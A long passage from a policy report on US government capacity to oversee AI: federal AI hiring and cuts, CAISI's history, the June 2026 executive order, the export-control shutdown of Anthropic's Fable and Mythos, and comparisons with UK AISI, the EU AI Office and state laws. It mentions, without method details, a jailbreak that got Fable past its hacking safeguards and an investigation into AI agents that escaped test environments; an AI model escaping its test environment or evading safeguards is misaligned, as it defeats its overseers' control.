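Some of the problems predate the freeze. In November 2024 the department's inspector general reported, in *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office*, that CDAO was overdue in producing an AI policy and a plan for carrying out the department's AI strategy. A year earlier, GAO had found that the Pentagon could not fully identify its AI workforce and recommended that someone be made responsible for doing so. By May 2026 the Pentagon had still not fully carried out GAO's advice on the AI workforce. GAO also found that the department had no plan to review the effects of its 2025 civilian job cuts. Without a list of its AI staff or a review of the cuts, the department cannot reliably say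 how much AI expertise it lost.

In August 2025 the Pentagon moved CDAO, which had reported to the Deputy Secretary of Defense, under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Some analysts warned that this would sideline the office, but Andrew Mapes, its acting second-in-command, said at an event covered in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that it could now move much more quickly. He may be right about delivering AI tools, since the department's January 2026 strategy puts speed first. But an office can speed up delivery while leaving the posts for checking the results empty. The Pentagon has accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and deal with the staffing problem.

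### Why hiring is slow and difficult

Brookings interviewed current and former technologists at eight agencies and lists several obstacles to staffing: low pay compared with the private sector, slow hiring, security clearances and limited chances of promotion. It adds that applicants often need inside knowledge of how federal hiring works. It does not estimate how much each obstacle matters, and the evidence for them is uneven.

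Pay is the most obvious obstacle. The law caps salaries in most white-collar federal jobs at a little under $200,000, while employees of frontier developers can hold shares worth millions. Lawrence and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2020, before the boom in generative AI, 60% of new machine-learning PhDs went into industry and less than 2% into government. But 24% went into universities, which also tend to pay much less than industry. Many researchers will evidently accept lower pay for interesting work, freedom and a recognised career, so higher federal salaries alone might not be enough.

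The delays continue after an agency has chosen someone. By May 2026 the US Tech Force, the Trump administration's recruiting programme for technologists, had hired roughly 200 people, but only ten had started work, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). Dawn Zimmer, the Energy Department's chief information officer, complained in June that bringing recruits on board was slow. Jobs that need a security clearance take longer still, and they probably include many of the posts most relevant to catastrophic risk, such as those testing whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon.

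Pete Waterman, who runs the government's programme for approving cloud services, wrote on LinkedIn in August that the preference for veterans in federal hiring had made it difficult to recruit through Tech Force. His employer temporarily put him on administrative leave over the post. This is only one case, but it gives other officials a reason to avoid publicly discussing what slows hiring, so public complaints may understate the problem.

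Agencies can avoid some of the delay through expedited hiring, such as direct-hire authority, which lets them fill certain jobs without the usual competitive procedure. Brookings found that nearly 33% of job advertisements mentioning AI used some kind of expedited hiring, compared with 17% of other technical advertisements, though most AI advertisements still followed the usual procedure.

The lack of a clear career path results partly from work that OPM did not finish. In a government-wide audit, GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies about their AI duties, and one gap it identified was again the missing occupational series. Without the series, an agency has to advertise for a model evaluator under a broader category, and a suitable candidate may never find the listing. Brookings noticed that some recent ads for jobs meant to speed up the use of AI mentioned neither AI nor technology.

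Agencies have reported shortages of expertise in other GAO audits too. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), which examined how agencies buy AI, lists access to subject matter experts among the main challenges, and the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that it had difficulty hiring and developing an AI workforce. These accounts are consistent, but agencies have an interest in giving them, because a staff shortage is a more comfortable explanation for slow progress than bad management and supports a request for a larger budget.

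### The hiring drive of 2023–24 and the cuts of 2025

President Biden tried to solve the staffing problem quickly with his October 2023 executive order on AI. It placed 150 requirements on federal agencies, and the largest group concerned government AI talent, according to Axios' *AI executive order looms over underfunded agencies* (2024). Congress had not yet agreed on that year's budget, so agencies had to plan many of the new jobs without knowing whether they could pay for them.

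The federal AI hiring drive was small compared with the size of the government. Officials expected it to bring in about 250 people by summer 2024 and planned another 500 hires between September 2024 and September 2025. Brookings found that the number of job advertisements mentioning AI rose from 184 in 2021 to 318 in 2024, or around 8% of that year's technical advertisements. The jobs included building and testing models, managing AI projects and advising on legal problems. Brookings doesn't report how many involved catastrophic risk, and most agencies were hiring mainly to use AI themselves.

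President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and his administration began large cuts to the federal workforce soon afterwards. Recruits from the hiring drive were especially vulnerable because new federal employees serve a probationary period, lasting up to three years at some agencies, when managers can dismiss them much more easily. At least a quarter of the AI job advertisements Brookings found since 2016 dated from 2024 or later, so many of the people hired through those would still have been on probation when the cuts began.

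Nobody seems to have counted how many of these recruits lost their jobs. Brookings cites departures from the US Digital Service and cuts to 18F, two in-house technology teams, to show that the government lost some technical staff, but says the number of AI specialists among them is unclear. It is also unclear how many of the 500 planned hires were made, since most of the recruiting period came after the change of president. The net gain from the hiring drive could therefore be anywhere from useful to almost zero.

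Between the start of 2025 and Brookings' report in April 2026, federal agencies advertised 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise. That is about 11 a month, compared with 26 AI-related advertisements a month in 2024. The two counts may use slightly different definitions, and an advertisement can lead to several hires or none. Even so, agencies were looking for fewer AI specialists while their reported uses of AI rose by more than two-thirds.

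Agencies with fewer staff may also supervise AI less closely. Rudolf Rojas, a technology manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, said in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because his department no longer had the people or contract support. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that he wants AI agents to do the work and report back. He would give them minimal privileges and require continuous monitoring and a good risk framework first. An adviser at Customs and Border Protection, speaking at the same event, favoured keeping humans involved, and the agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons said it used only specific models it could trust.

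Rojas's proposal may be sensible for routine work. But if the operators of power grids or payment systems reached the same conclusion for the same reason, fewer people would be watching when an agent made a serious mistake. Staff shortages could then add to catastrophic risk directly and also weaken the government's ability to regulate it. Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026), a commentary from the same month, urged the government to start rebuilding its expertise at once.

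### Recruiting again

By then the administration was already trying to rehire. At a graduation for the US Digital Corps, a fellowship for technologists, OPM director Scott Kupor said that "this government has starved for talent" (Robles (2026), in *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*). The Biden administration had also used many of OPM's recruiting methods, such as advertising one job for several agencies at once and using job websites for students (Newhouse (2026), in *After year of pushing employees out, OPM embraces familiar recruiting playbook*). In August OPM told agencies to put technical recruiting at the centre of their staffing plans and set a goal that at least 33% of outside hires be early in their careers (Newhouse (2026), in *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*).

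Tech Force is the largest of these efforts. OPM launched it in December 2025 to bring early-career technologists into government for two years, with a goal of 1,000 in the first group. About 60 had started work by June 2026 and about 500 by mid-November. At the pace since June, roughly 90 new starters a month, the programme would reach 1,000 in about May 2027. Keeping it at that size would mean replacing about 500 people a year as their terms ended.

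Parts of the programme serve particular agencies. NASA Force began in March, and the Pentagon followed with its own version, War Force (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent*). Kupor said in November that he planned more recruiting for individual departments. Some agencies are also recruiting for themselves. *After broad workforce cuts, Treasury unit looks to add new IT talent* (FedScoop, 2026) describes one example.

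Five hundred engineers is a real gain, but probably a small one for catastrophic risk, because the figure covers engineers of all kinds and few of them are likely to be testing frontier models. Langevin distinguishes "AI talent", such as people who can evaluate models, from "AI-enabling talent", such as procurement specialists, privacy experts and programme managers. An office that handles AI incident reports would need both, including people who have run a regulatory programme. Recent graduates seldom have that experience, and a two-year term leaves them little time to use it once they gain it. Brookings considers fixed-term programmes valuable but argues that agencies also need long-term technical staff to get the most out of them.

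GAO plans to build its own expertise more slowly. Its strategic plan for 2027–2032 includes hiring AI experts and monitoring how the government uses AI (Will 2026, *GAO to monitor government AI use, hire AI experts in coming years*). It already does some work on misuse, including a test in which Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok produced viable terror plans, according to a FedScoop headline. The July FRONTIER Act would require GAO to report annually on auditors' independence. GAO would need some of its new experts for these reports, and they would be among the few federal recruits whose work clearly concerned catastrophic AI risk.

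## Case histories of government AI testing bodies

CAISI, a small office, is the main civilian group of federal staff working on catastrophic AI risk. Britain and the European Union have comparable bodies, UK AISI and the EU AI Office. UK AISI has far more money and staff than CAISI, but neither has power over companies, whereas the EU AI Office has a law to enforce. Comparing the three helps to show whether a government lacks experts or fails to use the ones it has for other reasons.

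### From safety institute to CAISI

The Commerce Department founded the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, days after President Biden's executive order on AI, and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST develops measurements and standards but does not regulate companies, so the institute had to ask developers for access to their models. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to share major new models with the institute before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements left out other frontier developers and did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

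President Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, complaining that censorship and regulation had too often been justified as national security. He made it the industry's main point of contact in government for testing and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as AI helping with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. He also told it to examine foreign AI systems and resist foreign rules that burdened American companies.

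The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave CAISI the additional tasks of working with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, looking for back doors in adversaries' AI, and publishing, where appropriate, evaluations of how closely Chinese models follow Communist Party talking points. It also told several agencies, including CAISI, to prioritize recruiting leading AI researchers. The plan is not a statute, so the administration could drop any of these tasks without asking Congress.

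Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* cites two people familiar with the office who said it was still testing frontier models and doing research, as it had since the Biden administration. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who formerly led model alignment work at OpenAI, and many people consider its technical talent some of the strongest in Washington. CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in September 2025 and another in May 2026.

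CAISI's leadership was much less stable. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a respected former Anthropic researcher, became director, and the White House removed him after four days. Transformer reports that the administration's hostility to Anthropic was part of the reason. The government had found a qualified expert willing to take the job, so a shortage of talent did not cause this vacancy.

His successor, Chris Fall, resigned on 20 July. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a new director within weeks (*Trump AI security agency head resigns*). *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) noted that the departure left federal AI oversight without a permanent head, and in early November it still had none. Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering, runs both NIST, which has a 2026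 budget of about $1.8 billion, and CAISI.

### The June 2026 order and the halt to publishing

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave the leading role in testing to other agencies. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to design a classified set of tests and a voluntary access scheme. The tests will measure models' hacking skills and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Under the scheme, developers will give the government up to 30 days with such a model before other trusted partners receive it. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

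The NSA's director decides which models are covered and must consult a list of officials, none of them from the Commerce Department. Commerce has a say only in the design of the tests and the scheme, through NIST, and the order never mentions CAISI. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) compares the order with a draft from May and finds that the White House added Commerce's role later, by putting the commerce secretary in the consultation chain. The White House also shortened the review period, which was 90 days in the draft, although some in the industry wanted 14.

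The NSA is a reasonable choice for judging hacking skills, since its staff know a great deal about hacking and can keep secrets. But the order's tests cover only hacking. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen, or that evaded its developer's control, would not count as a covered frontier model unless it was also good enough at hacking. The Congressional Research Service sees a continuing shift in focus from the safety of AI systems towards protection against threats such as cyberattacks. It adds that the order relies on existing budgets and leaves it unclear which organisations should do technical work such as building the tests.

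Within days, administration officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. The Wall Street Journal's 9 June report, summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, described this as a pause while agencies carried out the order. CAISI could still test models and share results inside government. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing.

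Publishing a detailed account of how a model finds software flaws could help an attacker, but the halt also covered work with a clear public use. In a letter of 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, supported the NSA's involvement but asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped American researchers and businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. Anyone can already download DeepSeek's models, so an assessment of them gives away less than an assessment of an unreleased American one.

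Secrecy also makes it harder for other officials to learn, because a state official who wants to know how to judge a safety test can no longer read CAISI's new ones. It gives researchers who build their careers on publications less reason to join. The White House finished the voluntary scheme by early August but shared it only with the companies taking part, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Congressional staff drafting a mandatory system would therefore have to replace or build on rules they may not have seen.

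### The restrictions on Mythos and Fable

Ten days after the order, the government for the first time made a company restrict a frontier model. The decision concerned two versions of one Anthropic model, both released on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public and had safeguards meant to block dangerous hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few organisations to find and fix flaws in their own software. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company as saying that Anthropic had told the government several times that Fable was coming, and that the government had not objected.

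Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting Fable that got past some of its safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs what followed. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the discovery on a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

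On 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. both models were offline. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and the company had received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak.

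The letter relied on export controls, which normally stop sensitive goods and technology from reaching foreign rivals. It required a licence before any foreign citizen could use the models, including foreign citizens who were in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, it switched the models off for everyone.

The legal basis was weak. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees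 in Canada sued.

The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June Lutnick let selected American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June he lifted the remaining controls. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, although it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) describes the result as an uneasy truce in which Anthropic promised to work more closely with the government.

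#### Who decided

Lutnick signed the letter, but he was one of several people pushing for different outcomes. Transformer describes advisers and business leaders close to the president competing for influence, with Lutnick apparently less important than Bessent or the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. It relays Politico's list of seven officials who took part in early discussions of how to respond to Mythos, none of whom worked for CAISI. The NSA had been pressing for export controls before Fable's release, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. Security officials had lost trust in Anthropic after it expanded the list of organisations with access to Mythos. The list at one point included a South Korean telecoms company that the officials suspected of links to China.

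On this account, the jailbreak may have triggered the decision without being the main reason for it. Officials who already wanted tighter control over Mythos could have acted on Amazon's finding even if it was not very serious. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to help restore the models, and Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that the department's teams led the technical talks.

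#### What CAISI tested

CAISI's staff seem to have tested the model days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what it could do. He held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials on the Monday after the White House first responded. Transformer concludes that the evaluations had little influence.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, gave a different account (S&P Global, 2026). He told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call. When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of another part of the department, CAISI. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the letter, which the law did not require them to do.

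Kessler's answer implies that CAISI's work supported the letter, but does not include CAISI's findings. The only account of them comes from Anthropic, the company CAISI was testing. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI held that view of the old safeguards on 12 June, the letter went against its advice on Fable. But CAISI may have reached that view only later, and strong safeguards on Fable would not settle whether too many organisations had Mythos. CAISI could clear this up by publishing its assessment, but the White House has told it not to.

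CAISI's staff were well placed to settle the technical dispute. Anthropic found that older and weaker models, including some from other companies, could identify the same software flaws that Fable had in Amazon's report. Fable had also shown how to exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same. Anthropic had shown the report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who thought the government's response was far out of proportion.

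Fable could do harder tasks than the other models, so officials could have replied that a technique that got an easy task past the safeguards might work for a harder one too. Anthropic denied that Amazon's technique had exposed any ability unique to Mythos, but it had an obvious interest in saying so. Independent testers could have spent a few days trying the technique on harder tasks and reported the results. Instead, the officials' main technical evidence was one company's description of another company's product.

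### Knowledge, authority or will?

A simple shortage of expertise does not explain the decision, because the government employed people who could test the model and had apparently just done so. The administration was also willing to act. Although it had promised to keep regulation light, it took a trillion-dollar company's best product off the market within about a day of hearing about a problem.

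Nobody in the government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI. Even without the power to block a model, it would have had enough authority here if the commerce secretary had been required to obtain its written assessment before restricting a model and to explain any decision to depart from it. Officials would then have had to consider the evidence, and Congress would have had a record showing whether they had misunderstood the jailbreak or understood it and acted for other reasons.

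Some of the officials do seem to have misunderstood it. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, the officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts think no developer can currently provide. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* cites a Politico report that they considered Amazon's findings "proof" and were not persuaded by the arguments of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. These accounts come largely from anonymous participants with reputations to protect. Officials may also have had secret intelligence that made a small weakness look more serious.

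A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic, telling Axios that the company was overconfident and could have avoided the order by pausing access itself. The criticism is fair if the danger was real, since a developer that dismisses a warning gives officials little time to investigate. But it does not explain why the same officials made so little use of their own testers.

The same thing seems to have happened with OpenAI. Transformer reports that CAISI was only marginally involved when the administration delayed and then approved the company's GPT-5.6 that month. After two such cases in a few weeks, the problem seems to come more from CAISI's position in government than from the feud with Anthropic.

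Companies may have learned mainly about the government's power over them. An administration official said that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the government, and someone familiar with the matter called the result a "de-facto licensing regime". Kessler told Congress that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they stayed out of the voluntary scheme. In practice, the government can already hold back a model, but no statute sets the standard the model has to meet or specifies who should do the technical work. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that cuts to agencies, contradictory aims and openness to outside interests undermine trust in the administration's ability to oversee AI risks.

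Anthropic offered CAISI earlier access to its models and their safeguards, staff to work beside government evaluators, and a large allocation of computing power. This help would be valuable to an office with CAISI's budget, but CAISI would be testing Anthropic's product with Anthropic's own people and machines, and the company could withdraw the offer.

### The Super Intelligence Force and closer White House control

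CAISI's latest name change came from an order by President Trump. On 29 September he told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and not to acknowledge the older term, Stan (2026) reports in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Other parts of NIST adopted the term just as quickly. NIST's main page about AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), lists its last update as 30 September 2026.

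The new vocabulary makes catastrophic risk harder to understand. Researchers reserve "superintelligence" for systems that do not yet exist, but federal documents now use almost the same word for any AI. An official who reads about "super intelligence risks" in a memo may have to ask whether it refers to chatbots or to humans losing control of AI.

On 4 October the president announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers, religious organisations and others. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reports that he had met the heads of the largest companies the week before. The Force's leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor of the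 Office of Personnel Management. They answer to the president and Wiles. Trump also made Clayton his AI czar.

The Force had no budget, statutory authority or formal place in government when Trump announced it. Its members control intelligence, defence research and federal hiring, which could help with problems that cross departments. However, it does not include the Commerce Department. Ferguson is also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR over AI agents that escaped from their test environments, so companies may hesitate to be frank with the Force.

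The Force will need technical help to do more than hold meetings. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk signed a one-page voluntary safety accord at their meeting with the president. The accord has no deadlines or penalties, and the administration has not explained how it will monitor compliance. Someone will also have to read the work of the outside auditors that the Force has told developers to hire, and CAISI is an obvious candidate.

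CAISI's staff were also moving closer to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, describes a plan to have three senior CAISI officials report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department, but a Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios six months earlier to manage CAISI jointly with the department. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, cited two former officials who said CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The reports may describe the same arrangement at different stages.

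Critics fear that political advisers will soften or bury findings that embarrass the industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists argues that nonpartisan experts should shape policy on such powerful technology. The halt to publishing makes the critics' fear more plausible, because Cairncross helped order it and would now be one of CAISI's managers. If the White House suppressed an unwelcome result, outsiders would have no earlier public version to compare with the official one.

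Others think CAISI would gain influence and perhaps money. The Mythos decision supports the claim about influence, because the people who mattered were in or near the White House and CAISI was not. An honest assessment that reaches the president's advisers in time may be more useful than a public report that they ignore. The case that it would gain money is weaker. Kratsios's office has a budget of only $8 million and about 33 staff, so it cannot pay for more testers itself, though it could argue for them when the White House draws up its budget.

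If CAISI's staff briefed the White House but kept their jobs, budget and publishing decisions at Commerce, the arrangement could offer the benefits without most of the danger. Moving the three officials out altogether would be riskier because CAISI is small, has no permanent director, and might lose much of its technical leadership.

### How much money CAISI has

Published figures for CAISI's budget range from $10 million to more than $50 million, mainly because they cover different things. The best source is the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a July hearing that draws on NIST's budget request.

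| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $10 million | CAISI's yearly allocation, according to ABC News |
| About $15 million | The same allocation plus half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, according to Transformer |
| $27 million | CAISI's total in 2027 if Congress grants the administration's request |
| $56 million | All the AI work in one NIST programme in 2026, including CAISI's |
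| $73 million | The request for that whole programme in 2027 |

The administration asked for an extra $16.053 million to bring CAISI's budget to $27 million, so its existing budget must be about $11 million. That fits the $10 million in news reports, allowing for rounding and small adjustments. A figure of about $55 million for CAISI is probably the NIST programme's budget, which is about five times CAISI's.

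The loan makes funding for 2026 look better than it is, because an office can hardly offer permanent jobs with money that runs out after two years. If an evaluator costs $250,000 a year in pay, benefits and overheads, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing power. The request for 2027 would also support 34 new posts for AI work in the wider programme.

The administration requested more money for CAISI, which is evidence that it did not simply want to cut off the body's funding. The request included $5 million for research and for publishing evaluations of frontier models, two months before officials told CAISI to stop publishing. But Kessler's export-control bureau asked for $179 million more for enforcement, 11 times the increase for CAISI. The bureau polices many goods besides AI, so the two sums are not directly comparable, but they do suggest that the Commerce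 Department will find it easier to punish a company for spreading a dangerous model than to find out whether the model is dangerous. Some members of Congress want to write CAISI into law and give it more money.

### The UK AI Security Institute

UK AISI began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the British government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It has always had a much larger budget than its American counterpart, CAISI, and it has more than three times as many staff. The institute has quoted a budget of £66 million a year, and estimates based on two news reports are in line with that. ABC News puts CAISI's budget at $10 million, about one-eighth of the British figure, which implies roughly $80 million for UK AISI. Transformer puts CAISI's funding at $15 million and UK AISI's at almost six times that, or a little under $90 million.

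Higher pay explains less of the difference than one might expect. The British government lets the institute pay technical specialists more than normal civil service rates. In 2025 its advertisements for the most senior researchers offered £145,000, slightly more than half of it as a "technical talent allowance" on top of ordinary salary. That is roughly $190,000, close to the ceiling for most white-collar federal jobs in the United States, so the exemption raised British pay to about what the American government could already offer. The same salary may attract more people from AI companies in London than in San Francisco, but money for more posts, steady political support and interesting work probably matter too.

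The institute's staff are also better connected. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is the prime minister's adviser on AI, and in September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became interim director. The institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre and contributes to regulators' work. This is relevant to the argument about CAISI because it shows that technical staff can be close to the head of government and remain publicly visible.

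The documents that companies published with GPT-5.6 and with Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. Transformer takes this as a sign that UK AISI has been better at the work. It may well have been, with six times CAISI's funding, but company documents are an incomplete record. CAISI's staff could have reported problems that the company or the government preferred to keep secret, particularly after the administration tightened control over CAISI's results.

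The institute has no regulatory powers. It cannot make companies hand over a model, delay a release or fix a fault, so its influence depends on their cooperation and on ministers and regulators who do have powers. Britain's experience shows that a government can assemble capable testers before deciding what the law should be, but not that a testing body can protect the public without a law behind it.

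The Mythos decision also showed that, because most of the leading developers are American, an order from Washington could shut British experts out of the models they are best at testing. UK AISI's staff had helped test Fable's safeguards before release, but Lutnick's letter then required a licence for access by any foreign citizen anywhere, with no exception for allied governments' testers. When the White House finished its voluntary scheme in August, it was still unclear whether any foreign government would qualify for early access, and British officials did not answer questions from Axios.

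The British institute would be difficult to copy in Washington for other reasons. A British prime minister with a majority can usually create and fund an office with little trouble from Parliament, whereas CAISI depends on yearly decisions by Congress and on presidents who disagree about what it is for. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* reports that some American officials wanted the traditional security agencies to be in charge of national security work on AI. In Britain, one of the institute's leaders came from the intelligence agencies.

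### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office has the legal powers that CAISI and UK AISI lack. The European Commission set it up in 2024 and uses it to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which only the Commission can enforce. The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents.

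These duties took effect in August 2025, but the Act delayed the main enforcement powers by a year, to 2 August 2026. From then on, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models already on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

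A company that ignores the AI Office could lose billions, not just the goodwill it would lose by ignoring UK AISI. Companies therefore have much more reason to answer the Office's questions, but the Office's mistakes are also more serious. Its staff must be able to defend a finding against a developer's lawyers and engineers, and a test result good enough for a friendly exchange with a company might not hold up in court.

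The Commission put the Office's staff at more than 125 in 2025. That total includes people who fund research, promote the use of AI in Europe and coordinate national regulators, so it overstates the Office's size relative to CAISI. Only one unit works on AI safety. A fair comparison with UK AISI would count only the people who can test a frontier model or challenge a developer's safety case, and the total gives little indication of how many there are.

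The Office has tried to fill part of the gap with contractors. In 2025 the Commission offered contracts worth about €9 million for help assessing risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Outside specialists can start sooner than permanent staff and bring skills the Commission would struggle to recruit. But the Office still needs employees who can write the questions, notice when a contractor's test is too easy and decide what a worrying result means for a company's legal duties.

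Much of the EU AI Office's early work depends on a voluntary code of practice that sets out how developers can show they comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, while Meta refused. The Office can check signatories' actions against commitments they have already made, but its staff must judge for themselves whether a different approach by Meta meets the same legal duties, which takes more expertise.

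Enforcement will also show whether the Office can get information that American agencies already hold. Under the June order, the NSA and its partners may examine a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners see it, using secret tests. The EU declined to tell Axios whether it expected a place among those partners. Without one, the Office might not be able to start evaluating a model until Europeans were using it, even if American officials already knew about its most dangerous abilities.

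## State governments: bills, budgets and the offices that carry out AI laws

The closest American equivalents of the EU AI Office are in Sacramento and Albany. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank AEI, compares the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois and describes a common approach based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027. All three states need employees who can understand what the companies send.

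### More bills than legislators can study

The number of AI bills in state legislatures rose at least sixfold between 2023 and 2025. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, by the bill-tracking firm MultiState, gives fewer than 200 in 2023, more than 600 in 2024 and 1,200 in 2025. For 2026, *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by the startup advocacy group Engine, gives more than 1,500 bills in 45 states, while Transformer counts 1,346 in 48. The totals depend on what each tracker treats as an AI bill. For 2025, the National Conference of State Legislatures counted only 589 bills aimed at the private sector, according to IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026).

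Most legislatures are part-time and have few researchers. South Dakota has 105 legislators, who meet for about two months each winter, and roughly 60 legislative staff to cover every subject. Engine's total averages about 33 AI bills for each of the 45 states. A researcher who spent one day on each bill would need more than six working weeks, most of the South Dakota session. *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026), from the Free State Foundation, a free-market think tank, objects that legislators have had little chance to study the costs and benefits of what they propose.

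The objection is fair, but introducing a bill takes little effort, and most bills fail. Jamison and Palacios Figueroa (2026), in *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing*, count roughly 100 new laws in 2025 from more than 1,000 bills. Few of the bills concern catastrophic risk. According to Tech Policy Press' *Where state AI legislation stands half way into 2026* (2026), companion chatbots drew the most legislative activity, with more than 100 bills introduced and 14 states passing laws on them or something similar. A state senator who has sat through hearings on chatbots and children will know something about AI companies, but may never have heard a witness explain loss of control. At least a fifth of the legislators from each party who answered the Ohio poll were undecided even on who should regulate AI.

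Legislative calendars make it harder for states to respond to events. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold a regular session only every other year, and most other legislatures had finished their work for 2026 by the time OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July. Those legislatures cannot vote on a response until 2027 unless they hold a special session.

### California: two posts to receive the reports

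SB 53 divides the work among several offices. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), better known for coordinating the response to fires and earthquakes, receives incident reports and confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from companies' internal use of their models. Its reporting portal, linked from its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, is also open to the public. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation (McGuireWoods, 2025). Violations include false or misleading statements by companies.

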